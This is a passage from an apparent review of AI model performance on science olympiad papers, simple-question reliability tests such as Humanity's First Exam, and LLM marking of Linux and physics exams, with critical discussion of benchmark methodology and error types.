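The sizes of these gains are unreliable. *ScienceArena*'s main results also come from solving by subpart, yet some differ greatly from the scores in this comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 72.28 in the main results and 57.44 in the comparison on the Chinese chemistry paper. On the international physics paper, it has 29.45 and 27.30, while GPT-5.5 has 22.08 and 25.63. Zhao and colleagues describe the comparison as archived, so the models or the marking may have changed between the two sets of runs. The direction of the effect still looks solid, because solving by subpart comes out ahead in 15 of the 16 cases even if the main results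 replace the scores on the right of each arrow. The exception is GPT-5.5 on the Chinese physics paper, where solving by subpart scores 270.3 against 285.6.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from focusing on one subpart while keeping the relevant context. Focus is a plausible reason because solving by subpart hides later questions until the model reaches them. In the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, several models made more mistakes on a first problem when a second one followed it. Better coherence with earlier answers is an unlikely reason, because a model that writes one long solution also has its earlier results in its context.

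Answer length may matter as much. A model that answers ten subparts separately has a full token limit for each, while one complete solution has to fit within a single limit. The models in *R-Horizon* often used too many tokens on early problems and stopped before the last. Longer answers also score higher when the marking scheme rewards each step. The prompt for solving by subpart tells the model to show enough reasoning for the grader to find the steps that earn partial credit, so some of the gain could come from showing more steps rather than from better physics.

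Retries could add to the advantage. If a reply is empty, incomplete or too vague to mark, for example because the model ran out of tokens, the software asks again up to five times and keeps the first valid reply. This recovers missing answers but doesn't give the model extra chances to correct wrong ones. It works better on single subparts than on a complete solution, where a reply might cover most of the problem but omit the end.

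*ScienceArena* does not separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same total tokens and number of retries, then measure which subparts improve. If solving by subpart improves coherence, it should help mainly with dependent subparts. If it prevents answers from being cut short, it should help with the last subparts, whether or not they depend on earlier ones.

### What the medallists found

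In physics, the medallists found that the models were strong at short derivations and weaker at keeping a long solution consistent. A wrong approximation or variable definition near the start could carry through later subparts. Solving one subpart at a time did not prevent this, because the mistake stayed in the conversation and the model kept building on it.

The clearest physics case is part C of the second problem on the 2025 international paper, which concerns a mechanical system whose parts affect one another. GPT-5 wrote detailed equations but did not recognise that the total force stays constant, and it omitted the required case analysis. The medallists gave it zero out of one for each of the first two subparts. Those two points are about a quarter of the 8.2 it lost on the whole paper.

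Error-carried-forward marking offers limited help with mistakes like this, because a candidate with the wrong physical picture may use equations that do not apply, leaving no correct method to credit.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake on the first problem of the 2025 chemistry paper. At subpart 1.3 it had the wrong carbon skeleton, so its structure did not match the molecular formula in the question. It suggested that the formula contained a typo, and it scored zero. At subpart 1.6 its reactions were partly reasonable, but it applied them to a decalin-like skeleton with two fused rings instead of the correct three. It got no marks for the three compounds it had to identify. The medallists would have accepted reasoning from a wrong structure if that structure had been definite and chemically possible, but the model did not give one.

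The medallists also recorded cases where a model had the right theory but failed to connect it to a graph. On one subpart, GPT-5 identified the right curve and analysed it correctly but used the wrong point on it, scoring 0.3 out of 0.5. On another, it misjudged the frequency of a peak and scored 0.3 out of 0.6. *ScienceArena* presents the 2025 papers as text with the figures described, so GPT-5 probably misused a description rather than misread an image.

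Across all fourteen models, scores on physics subparts that depended on figures were almost as high as on the others, at 77.6% against 79.7%. In chemistry the gap was much wider, at 63.3% against 83.1%. Models scored 34.7% on questions about stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. They often named the right type of reaction but could not specify the exact product. Most of these scores come from figures described in words, so they reflect the models' reasoning about structures and graphs more than their ability to see them.

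### The same questions with an image, a description or neither

To isolate the effect of the input, Zhao and colleagues chose 12 subparts that depend on a figure, four from each science. They gave each subpart to 12 models that accept images, four times in each of three forms.

| Input | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 78.8% | 53.7% | 85.8% | 72.8% |
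| Checked text description | 81.6% | 48.7% | 85.0% | 71.7% |
| No figure | 55.5% | 17.7% | 76.5% | 49.9% |

Overall, a good description worked about as well as the image. Images had a small advantage in chemistry, where a description can easily lose details of a structure. In physics the description did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

The bottom row shows the results of an image removal test, which resemble those for the Indian chemistry and biology questions. Models lost most of their chemistry score without the figure but kept nearly nine tenths of their biology score. Many of the biology questions may not have needed the figure, or the models may have guessed well from the options. In physics, a model can earn marks for choosing the right method even if it cannot get the final number. With only four subparts per science, a different selection could change these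 results considerably.

### Scores on the 2026 papers

Five of the thirteen competitions took place in 2026. For India's chemistry olympiad, every model got text descriptions of the figures, as with the older papers. For the other four 2026 competitions, Zhao and colleagues showed the original question pages to the eight models whose interfaces accepted images. The other six models received text with figure descriptions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and human reviewers corrected, so they did not have to interpret the figures themselves. The last column averages results from the two papers shown and from the US and Nordic-Baltic physics papers.

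| Model | Input | International physics, 2026 (out of 30) | International chemistry, 2026 (60) | Average of four papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Images | 29.75 | 55.1 | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Images | 29.75 | 54.9 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Images | 29.75 | 54.2 | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Descriptions | 29.75 | 49.0 | 87.8% |
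| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | Descriptions | 29.75 | 48.5 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | Descriptions | 27.75 | 49.5 | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Images | 28.00 | 50.4 | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | Descriptions | 29.75 | 46.7 | 85.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (April 2026) | Images | 27.25 | 45.1 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Images | 26.05 | 46.0 | 79.9% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (February 2026) | Images | 20.75 | 40.5 | 71.0% |
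| MiniMax M2.7 (April 2026) | Descriptions | 27.00 | 27.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Images | 21.95 | 31.9 | 68.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (April 2026) | Descriptions | 22.80 | 29.8 | 63.8% |

Six models lost only a quarter of a point on the international physics paper, and three of them did so without seeing any figures. Four models got full marks on the US physics paper. The Nordic-Baltic paper was harder. GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 out of 72, and no other model scored above 51.5. All the leading developers have released newer models since, so these scores are a lower bound on what the best models of late 2026 can do.

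When Zhao and colleagues reran three of the models on the two international exam papers, GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 in physics every time. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied by up to 2.5 points in physics and almost 5 in chemistry. A difference of a point or two between neighbouring models in the table is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The July 2026 international papers are the only ones that appeared after every model's release. The eight papers from 2025 and earlier were public at least several weeks before the first model came out, and months before most of the others. India's chemistry paper came out in January 2026, after Gemini 3 Flash but before the other models. The Nordic-Baltic paper followed in late April and the US paper in May, in the same months as several of the models. A model released before a paper could still have been trained on it, because a company can update a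 model without changing its name. In a small check for memorised answers, Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in some questions. The three models they tested gave the new answer in 69 of 72 attempts and never gave the old one.

On older papers, the strongest models have outscored the best students in two of the three sciences. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 on the 2025 international physics paper, where the best student got 29.2 on theory. On the 2023 biology paper, it scored 431 out of 453 and the best student scored 395. In chemistry it scored 48.95, well above the gold-medal cutoff but below the top student's 57.1. In all three cases it worked from text descriptions of the figures, while the students had to read the figures themselves.

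Medal claims also depend on how researchers set the cutoff. Real medals count the experimental exam as well, so researchers who test only theory have to set their own. Yu and colleagues set the gold cutoff for the 2025 physics olympiad at 19.7 points, while Zhao and colleagues set it at 23.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 22.7 in *HiPhO* is gold by Yu's cutoff but silver by Zhao's. Zhao's cutoff is stricter than the competition's, because at least 16 of the 37 gold medalists scored below it on theory.

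### PhysElite and all-or-nothing marking

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) reports much lower scores. It tested 18 models on 11,586 problems from the training materials of Chinese physics contestants. Grok-4.2 did best, with 33.7% of answers correct, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had led the *HiPhO* ranking, scored 24.0% and 21.8%. Trained students scored 48.5%.

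Part of the difference comes from the marking. An answer to a multi-part problem counts as correct only if every subpart is right. A model that gets each of three independent subparts right 70% of the time would get the whole problem right only 34% of the time. When the judges marked each step of the working instead, Grok-4.2 scored 47.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.6%. Olympiad marking schemes are closer to this step-by-step marking.

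The comparison with students is also uneven. Two or three students attempted each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept only the best result. Each model attempted each problem once in Chinese and once in English, and its score was the average of the two.

Some of the problems may be unsolvable as written. In one published example, the solver must build a spectrometer from a CD, measure how a light sensor responds to different colours and find the temperature of a lamp's filament. The expected answer is about 2,940 K, but nobody can take the measurements without the equipment. Xu and colleagues checked 800 problems and found no faults in the solutions, but they were mainly comparing their records with the original materials and could have missed flaws in the originals.

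Such flaws have lowered scores on physics tests other than *PhysElite*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine text-only questions from six of these tests. For three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The model was at fault in only four. One marking program had rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equal value √6P/18. On PHYBench, which includes olympiad-level problems, correcting the marking and removing faulty questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 26.5% to 90.2%. *PhysElite*'s marking is probably better because it uses AI judges that should recognise equivalent formulas, but its low scores need the same kind of review before anyone treats them as a measure of ability.

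Xu and colleagues describe the errors in 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6. About two thirds occurred in setting up the problem, when the model misread the situation, chose the wrong law or misjudged the geometry. Another 18% were algebraic, and 6% were numerical. The large share of setup errors agrees with the medallists' view that models go wrong early.

In one problem, a satellite circles the Earth once a day in a slightly oval orbit and has to stay above a country 2° wide at the equator. The satellite moves faster when it is closer to the Earth, so seen from the ground it swings east and west of its average position by about 2e radians each way, where e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. The full swing of 4e has to fit within 2°, or 0.035 radians, so e can be at most 0.0087. Claude Opus 4.6 did its arithmetic correctly but set e equal to the whole 2° and answered 0.035,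 which is four times too large.

The role of figures in *PhysElite* is less clear. Every problem comes with at least one diagram, but o3-mini, which got only the text, came third with 26.2%, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The text may make many of the diagrams unnecessary, but Xu and colleagues did not test how removing the images affects a model's score.

*PhysElite* also raises doubts about how far olympiad results extend to less familiar problems. Students scored lower as the difficulty rating rose, but most models did worst on medium-difficulty problems and better on the hardest ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers train models on competition problems, which the hardest questions resemble, and that everyday practice exercises are less familiar to the models. Faulty questions could produce the same pattern if they are more common among the medium problems, but they should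 then have lowered the students' scores too.

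## Simple questions asked repeatedly: Humanity's First Exam

A model can fail an olympiad problem because the science is hard, so olympiad scores are weak evidence of how dependably it does simple things. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up entirely of simple questions. The paper put 544 prompts to 18 models and measured the share that each model answered correctly every time. For one prompt, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

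### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues built a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media posts in which users showed new models failing elementary tasks, published lists of failures, and elementary reasoning exams. They used this set to define 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours, then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each tested one ability.

Each seed question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and so simple that failure by a leading model would look absurd. In May and June 2026, five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7) attempted each candidate seed four times, and the researchers dropped any that produced no errors. This left 321 seeds, of which 136 are in the finished test. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest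 Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered each of the 136 correctly.

Each seed has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, making a family of four prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists 79 families with images (316 prompts) and 57 that are text only (228 prompts). The text-only families cover tasks such as manipulating symbols by a fixed rule, obeying an awkward formatting instruction and doing basic arithmetic. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train models on them.

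### What counts as solving a family

The models attempted each prompt six times, without web search or code tools. The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from one question to a family of four prompts. It is the chance that a model answers every prompt in the family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 right answers out of 16.

Family pass@4 is the more lenient measure. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean one right answer among all 16 or at least one for each of the four prompts. Under the first reading, a model can pass even if it gets one of the prompts wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the strict and lenient measures the Family Reliability Gap.

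Their method builds on the work of Yao and colleagues, whose pass^k estimator gives a prompt a value of 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' values. If Kelly and colleagues use this estimator, one wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers its score from 1 to 1/3.

Family pass^4 can detect changes that an overall score would hide. When Newton and colleagues reworded a medical exam paper three times, GPT-4o's total score barely changed, but it could still have got different questions wrong each time. A model that did so would lose most of its credit on family pass^4.

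### Results for the 18 models

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra led on family pass^4 with 92.4% and answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon came next, with 97.3% and 96.8% on single attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

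The 92.4% is the share of question families passed, and a family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong. Astra's error rate on single answers was 2.2%, or about one in 45. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) treats the failure rate for families as a rate for questions, writing that about one easy question in thirteen still trips up the best model on repeated tries.

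### Comparison with independent errors

If every answer had the same chance of being right and errors were independent, Astra's family pass^4 would be 0.978^16, or about 70%. Its actual score was 22 points higher. The same calculation gives 52% for a single-attempt accuracy of 96% and 72% for one of 98%. The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so they were much more consistent than their single-attempt accuracy would suggest.

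The difference means errors cluster in certain families. Astra answered each of the 544 prompts six times and got about 72 of the 3,264 answers wrong. The table compares its result with three ways those 72 errors could have been distributed.

| Distribution of the 72 errors | Families with an error | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all the prompts | About 56 | 70% |
| Every attempt at 12 prompts, each in a different family | 12 | 91% |
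| Every attempt at 12 prompts that make up three whole families | 3 | 98% |
| Actual result for GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 to 15 | 92.4% |

The range in the last row follows from the estimator. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families out of 136. A family with any error loses between two thirds and all of its score, so between 11 and 15 families contained errors. In those families, Astra got an average of five to seven out of 24 answers wrong.

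If errors were random, asking several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all of them. This is less dependable when errors cluster on particular prompts. Suppose a model gets 18 of a family's 24 answers right. It might be right about three quarters of the time on each of the four prompts, and then taking the most common answer would usually work. Or it might always get three prompts right and the fourth wrong, and then the most common answer to the fourth would still be wrong. The family score is close to zero in both cases.

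Because failures cluster, someone who plans to use a model for a particular task can probably find a persistent weakness by trying the task several times beforehand. o4-mini also failed mostly on the same middle-school problems each time, but that experiment had no variants, so it could not show whether a slightly different figure would have changed the result.

### How much of the error is visual

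Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Rojas gives a partial breakdown, in which 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects.

Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so most errors would involve images even if images were no harder than text. Dividing each share of the errors by the matching share of the prompts gives 1.26 for images (73 / 58) and 0.64 for text (27 / 42), so a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the 73% would exclude errors in which a model read an image correctly but reasoned badly about it.

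The ratio may not hold for each model. If the 73% is based on the pooled errors of all 18 models, most of those errors came from the weaker models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's errors could have a different mix.

The share of perception errors also depends on what a test contains. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests 24 models on 522 tasks, attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show, such as earlier events or hidden objects, and 5% to faulty logic. Ga and Chang attribute 43% of failures to perception on the Korean Earth Science paper, which requires more scientific knowledge. Comparing these percentages can't show whether models' vision is getting better or worse.

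### Why longer reasoning helps less with images

Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning improved answers to image prompts far less than answers to text and symbolic ones. This fits how these models work. On a text task, a model can write down each step and check it against the exact wording of the question. An image, however, enters the model as a fixed set of vectors. Longer reasoning can make better use of these vectors, for instance by listing objects one at a time before counting them, but it can't restore a detail that the vision encoder left out.

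The test conditions may have widened the difference. The models had no code tools, so they could not run a program to crop or enlarge part of an image. A product with such tools might read small details more reliably, so the result applies only to models reasoning without them.

A second look doesn't always help either. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the three models' failures, while clicking or dragging incorrectly caused 7.4%. The most common fault was misjudging depth in a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene.

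Some of these puzzles showed the model a new screenshot after every action so that it could check the result. Perception errors still caused 85 of the 129 failures on them, so new screenshots don't reliably correct a misreading. We can't tell from this figure how often they do, because it covers only failures and leaves out attempts where the model noticed a misreading and went on to succeed.

Even on puzzles that required imagining an object rotated, folded or cut, 35 of 63 failures began with a misreading. Reasoning carefully about how a shape turns helps little if the model has misread the starting shape.

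### Basic vision in late 2026

Despite the perfect family pass@4 scores, results from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception released in the same month, make it doubtful that the leading models have every basic visual skill and merely use it inconsistently. The test uses pass@3, so one right answer in three attempts is enough. The table shows four of its six lowest-scoring abilities.

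| Ability | Average pass@3 | Questions that every model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 16.0% | 61.8% |
| Recognising the content of text | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Visual reasoning | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| Recognising contours | 39.5% | 24.6% |

The averages include weaker models, but the last column also limits how high the best ones can have scored. Every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions, so none can have scored above 38.2%. The best score was 45.3% for recognising text and 50.0% for visual reasoning. The questions that every model failed show a lack of ability rather than inconsistency, at least within three attempts.

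The pictures probably explain the difference from Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that looked trivial and that most human raters could answer, so their test covers the easy end of each skill. A model that can count mugs on a table may still miscount the objects in a crowded scene, so high scores on easy images don't show where its counting starts to fail.

A model's overall rank is also a poor predictor of its particular skills. GPT-6 Astra scored below Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception in *HumanSightBench*, and Qwen-3.8-Max scored below Seed-Evolving on counting and visual reasoning.

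Different models often fail in the same way, which makes them less useful for checking each other. On tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Some of this agreement is expected, since a task built around one difficulty gives models few other ways to fail.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that two independently trained families of models had trouble with the same tasks. Both families use similarly designed vision encoders, so the fault could lie in the encoder or in how the language model processes its output. But the comparison was only of existing models, and testing the explanation would require changing the encoder while keeping the rest of the model the same.

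### How the selection of questions affects the scores

Every seed in Humanity's First Exam had made at least one panel model fail, so the exam is not a random sample of easy questions. Models probably do better on the easy questions people ordinarily ask, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% is not a measure of its general accuracy on simple tasks.

Some seeds may also have passed the filter by chance. The five panel models together made 20 attempts at each seed. If each attempt had a 98% chance of success, at least one would still fail 33% of the time. The test therefore probably includes both questions that expose real weaknesses and questions that models rarely get wrong.

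The choice of panel could also affect the ranking. Two of its models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same developer, this filter would make the test slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This could account for part of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead, though the published scores don't show how much.

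Small differences in the ranking are uncertain. With 136 families, the margin of error on a score of 92.4% is roughly four points either way. Scores also change with how much a model reasons, as Rojas notes, so a developer's settings can move the model up or down the list.

The claim that these questions are easy for people also needs some qualification. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. People make mistakes when they count mugs or read coloured letters. Their score isn't comparable to the 92.4%, because they didn't have to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

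The test will probably get harder. Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. If winning questions are added to later versions of the test, a model's score could fall even if the model hasn't changed.

### What the results mean for a multi-part exam

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam are single-turn. The model answers one question and the conversation ends, so an error on one prompt can't affect the next. In the velocity-time question, by contrast, a single misreading made all four answers wrong. Humanity's First Exam can indicate how likely such a misreading is, but not how it affects later answers.

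The 97.8% is not a reliable basis for estimating how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get all ten subparts of an exam question right. Raising it to the tenth power (0.978^10) gives 80%, but the filter on the seeds makes this estimate too low for ordinary questions. Linked steps can also be harder than the same steps alone, as the arithmetic chains showed, which makes the estimate too high. The two effects are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

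Evidence from longer tasks suggests that a model's consistency on an easy task overstates its consistency on a harder one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared models on 618 "compound" tasks and their easier "twins". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% of the twins on some attempts but not all, compared with 27% of the compound tasks. These tasks involve using software rather than answering exam questions, but they also require a model to get many things right in one attempt.

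The visual results are more directly relevant, because reading an exam figure often involves counting grid squares, following an arrow or matching a coloured line to its label. Most of the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam involve similar skills. In the middle-school test, o4-mini got the area of a parallelogram wrong because it miscounted squares. But exam figures are usually drawn to be easy to read, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon got full marks on the Korean entrance exam. Those scores don't rule out occasional misreadings, because one sitting doesn't show how often a model would get full marks.

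Researchers could measure that by applying the family method to exam questions. They could take a multi-part question that requires a figure, draw three more versions with different values, and have a model attempt each version several times in fresh conversations. Marking every subpart separately, with and without error carried forward, would show whether the model misreads the same figure each time and how many marks it loses on later subparts because of each misreading.

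## AI marking of sequential and figure-based exam answers

A model that marks exams faces the same two difficulties as one that takes them. It must read figures correctly, including any the student drew, and keep track of how later answers depend on earlier ones. It must also decide how many marks to deduct for each mistake, which under error-carried-forward rules can depend on what the student wrote several subparts earlier.

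### A Linux exam with 1,200 answers

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) compared four models with three instructors at the University of Vigo in Spain. In an operating systems exam, second-year students had 90 minutes on a Linux server to write commands for 16 tasks, such as creating, copying or searching files. The instructors independently marked 1,200 answers, using a rubric that lists accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. The models marked the same answers once without the rubric and once with it.

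| Marker | Agreement without rubric | Agreement with rubric | Average error per answer with rubric | Students failed with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.100 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.124 | 41 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.132 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.126 | 42 |
| The three instructors | – | 0.949 | 0.028 | 34 to 39 |

Agreement is the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two markers' scores always rise and fall by the same amount. The average error is in exam points. The last column gives the published failure rates as numbers of students, assuming a class of 87, which fits all the rates.

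Every model agreed more closely with the instructors when it had the rubric. Gemini came closest, but its average error was still more than three times the average difference between instructors. If the 16 tasks add up to the exam's 10 points, an average task is worth 0.63 points, and Gemini's average error is about a sixth of that. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the agreement measure excludes constant differences in severity for the models but includes them for the instructors. The instructors gave partial credit to only about a quarter of the answers and gave the rest either full marks or zero.

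Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the rubric matters more than the choice of model. Their data only narrowly support this. The rubric raised agreement by 0.05 to 0.07, while the best and worst models differed by 0.04 to 0.05. The exact benefit of the rubric is also uncertain, because the printed prompt for the version without a rubric has a slot for the correct answer, although they report leaving that answer out.

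They also conclude, on weak evidence, that agreement falls as tasks get harder, and they advise teachers to let AI mark the easier ones. When Gemini used the rubric, its agreement with the instructors stayed between 0.880 and 0.894 at all four levels of difficulty. Claude and GLM agreed with the instructors less on basic file tasks than on the most advanced ones.

### Consistent answers that lose marks

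Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues read individual answers and found a recurring fault that doesn't show in the averages. Some tasks used files or folders that the student had created in an earlier task. If the student's name for a file differed from the one in the model solution, the language models took marks off later answers for using it, even though it was the right name for that student's file. The models were given one question and one answer at a time, so their input didn't show where the name came from.

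Suppose an exam has four linked tasks worth 0.5 points each. In the first, the student has to create a folder for backups and can choose its name. The student names it "copies", while the reference solution uses "backup".

| Task | Model solution | Student's command | Marked in sequence | Marked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Create a folder for backups | `mkdir ~/backup` | `mkdir ~/copies` | 0.5 | 0.5 |
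| (b) Copy notes.txt into it | `cp ~/notes.txt ~/backup` | `cp ~/notes.txt ~/copies` | 0.5 | 0 |
| (c) Make the copy read-only | `chmod 444 ~/backup/notes.txt` | `chmod 444 ~/copies/notes.txt` | 0.5 | 0 |
| (d) Save a list of the folder's contents | `ls ~/backup > ~/list.txt` | `ls ~/copies > ~/list.txt` | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 0.5 |

- In (a), both markers give full marks, because the task allows any name.
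- In (b), a marker who has read (a) knows that "copies" is the backup folder. A marker who sees only (b) finds a folder that appears in neither the question nor the solution, and gives nothing.
- In (c), the command and the permission code are right. The marker who sees only this answer again rejects the location.
- In (d), the student lists the right folder, but the same marker takes it for the wrong one.

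The student loses 1.5 points despite making no mistakes. The pass mark in Spain is 5 out of 10, so a student who deserved 6.0 would fail with 4.5. A more lenient marker might take off only half the points for each unexpected name, and the student would then pass with 5.25.

If the question had required the name "backup", the student would have made one real mistake. Under error carried forward, the student would lose at most the 0.5 points for (a) and keep at least 1.5. A marker who compared each command separately with the solution could give zero for all four.

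The same thing can happen in physics. In the velocity-time question, a student who misreads the graph and gets 1.75 m/s² in (a) should write 5.25 N in (c). A marker who sees only (c) and the official answer of 6 N has no reason to give full marks.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues did not count how often this fault occurred. They describe the 16 tasks as independent elsewhere, so probably only a few were linked. The fault can't have affected most answers, because overall agreement was high. An exam made up mainly of dependent subparts would be much more exposed to it.

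They argue that giving the model the whole exam would only partly solve the problem, because human examiners also work out what a student was trying to do. That may be true of muddled answers, but in the backup example the student's first command is enough to judge the answer without guessing what the student intended.

Giving a model more of the exam can also cause mistakes. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam that 70 students in Munich took in January 2024. One group of linked questions introduced a new table partway through. In 34 comments on the question that followed, GPT-4 still used the data from the start of the group. Other questions supplied an intermediate value for students who had not solved the previous part. GPT-4 sometimes ignored that value and treated answers based on it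 as wrong. GPT-4 is now old, but a newer model would still need information about which table or value applies to each subpart.

### Physics answers with a right, wrong or missing solution

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the range across models. The rank correlation is 1 when a model ranks the work in the same order as the human markers, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

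| Work marked | Help for the model | Average error, share of available marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 answers to Durham University exam questions | None | 20–25% | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions | None | 9–19% | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same | Correct solution | 7–11% | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same | False solution | 22–38% | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 55 sets of five essays | None | 10–25% | −0.01 to 0.15 |
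| The same | Guidance and marked examples | 3–6% | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| 100 sets of 14 plots | Scoring scale and the preceding notebook | 6–10% | 0.84 to 0.91 |

On a Durham question worth five marks, the typical error was one mark or slightly more. Some of this error may come from the human marking, since only the person who set each question marked the answers to it. The models marked without solutions because the university doesn't release them, and many departments have the same restriction. Errors tended to be larger on questions with more marks, which usually involve several steps.

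Yeadon and colleagues could not get real exam scripts for these structured questions, so they reused answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They treat the results as an upper limit on how well the models would do in practice. Real students might make stranger mistakes, leave out steps or carry an early error through a whole page.

Providing a correct solution reduced every model's error on the school and textbook questions. The best result, 6.5% for Claude, came close to the 5.1% by which individual human markers differed from the majority mark. False solutions, which DeepSeek produced by altering the right answer (for example, by doubling it or changing its sign), increased the error. With false solutions, models deducted between 29% and 60% of the marks on average from the 652 answers that deserved full marks, compared with about 4% to 12% in the other two conditions.

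The prompt told the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, so part of this effect comes from following instructions. But real marking software would probably use similar instructions, and even a correct official solution can act like a false one. If a student carried 1.75 m/s² forward, the printed answer of 6 N is the wrong target, just as "backup" was the wrong folder name. The experiment did not include such cases, but a model that rejects correct physics because it differs from a faulty solution may well reject a student's consistent working because it differs from a correct solution.

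The essays show that a model can have a small average error without being able to tell which essays are better. After the models saw five sets of essays with their marks, their errors fell below the average difference between two human markers, which was 6.8 marks out of 100. Yet their ranking of the essays was still almost unrelated to the human ranking, because they had learnt only what marks the essays usually get. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, so nobody could have matched them reliably.

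### Plots, software diagrams and handwriting

The models did best on plots. Yeadon and colleagues had the three models that accept images mark plots from 0 to 5, according to whether they were scientifically correct and had sensible axes, units and labels. Gemini 3 Pro's total for a set of 14 plots differed from the human total by an average of 4.2 marks out of 70. Pairs of human markers differed from each other by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

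This task is much less visually demanding than marking a typical exam figure. The plots were generated by code, and the models, unlike the human markers, also saw the notebook leading up to each one. Some of the work was by AI and averaged 40.7 marks, compared with 64.3 for the students' work. Such a wide gap makes the work easier to rank correctly. The study included no hand-drawn graphs or circuits, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell that a student has plotted one point wrongly.

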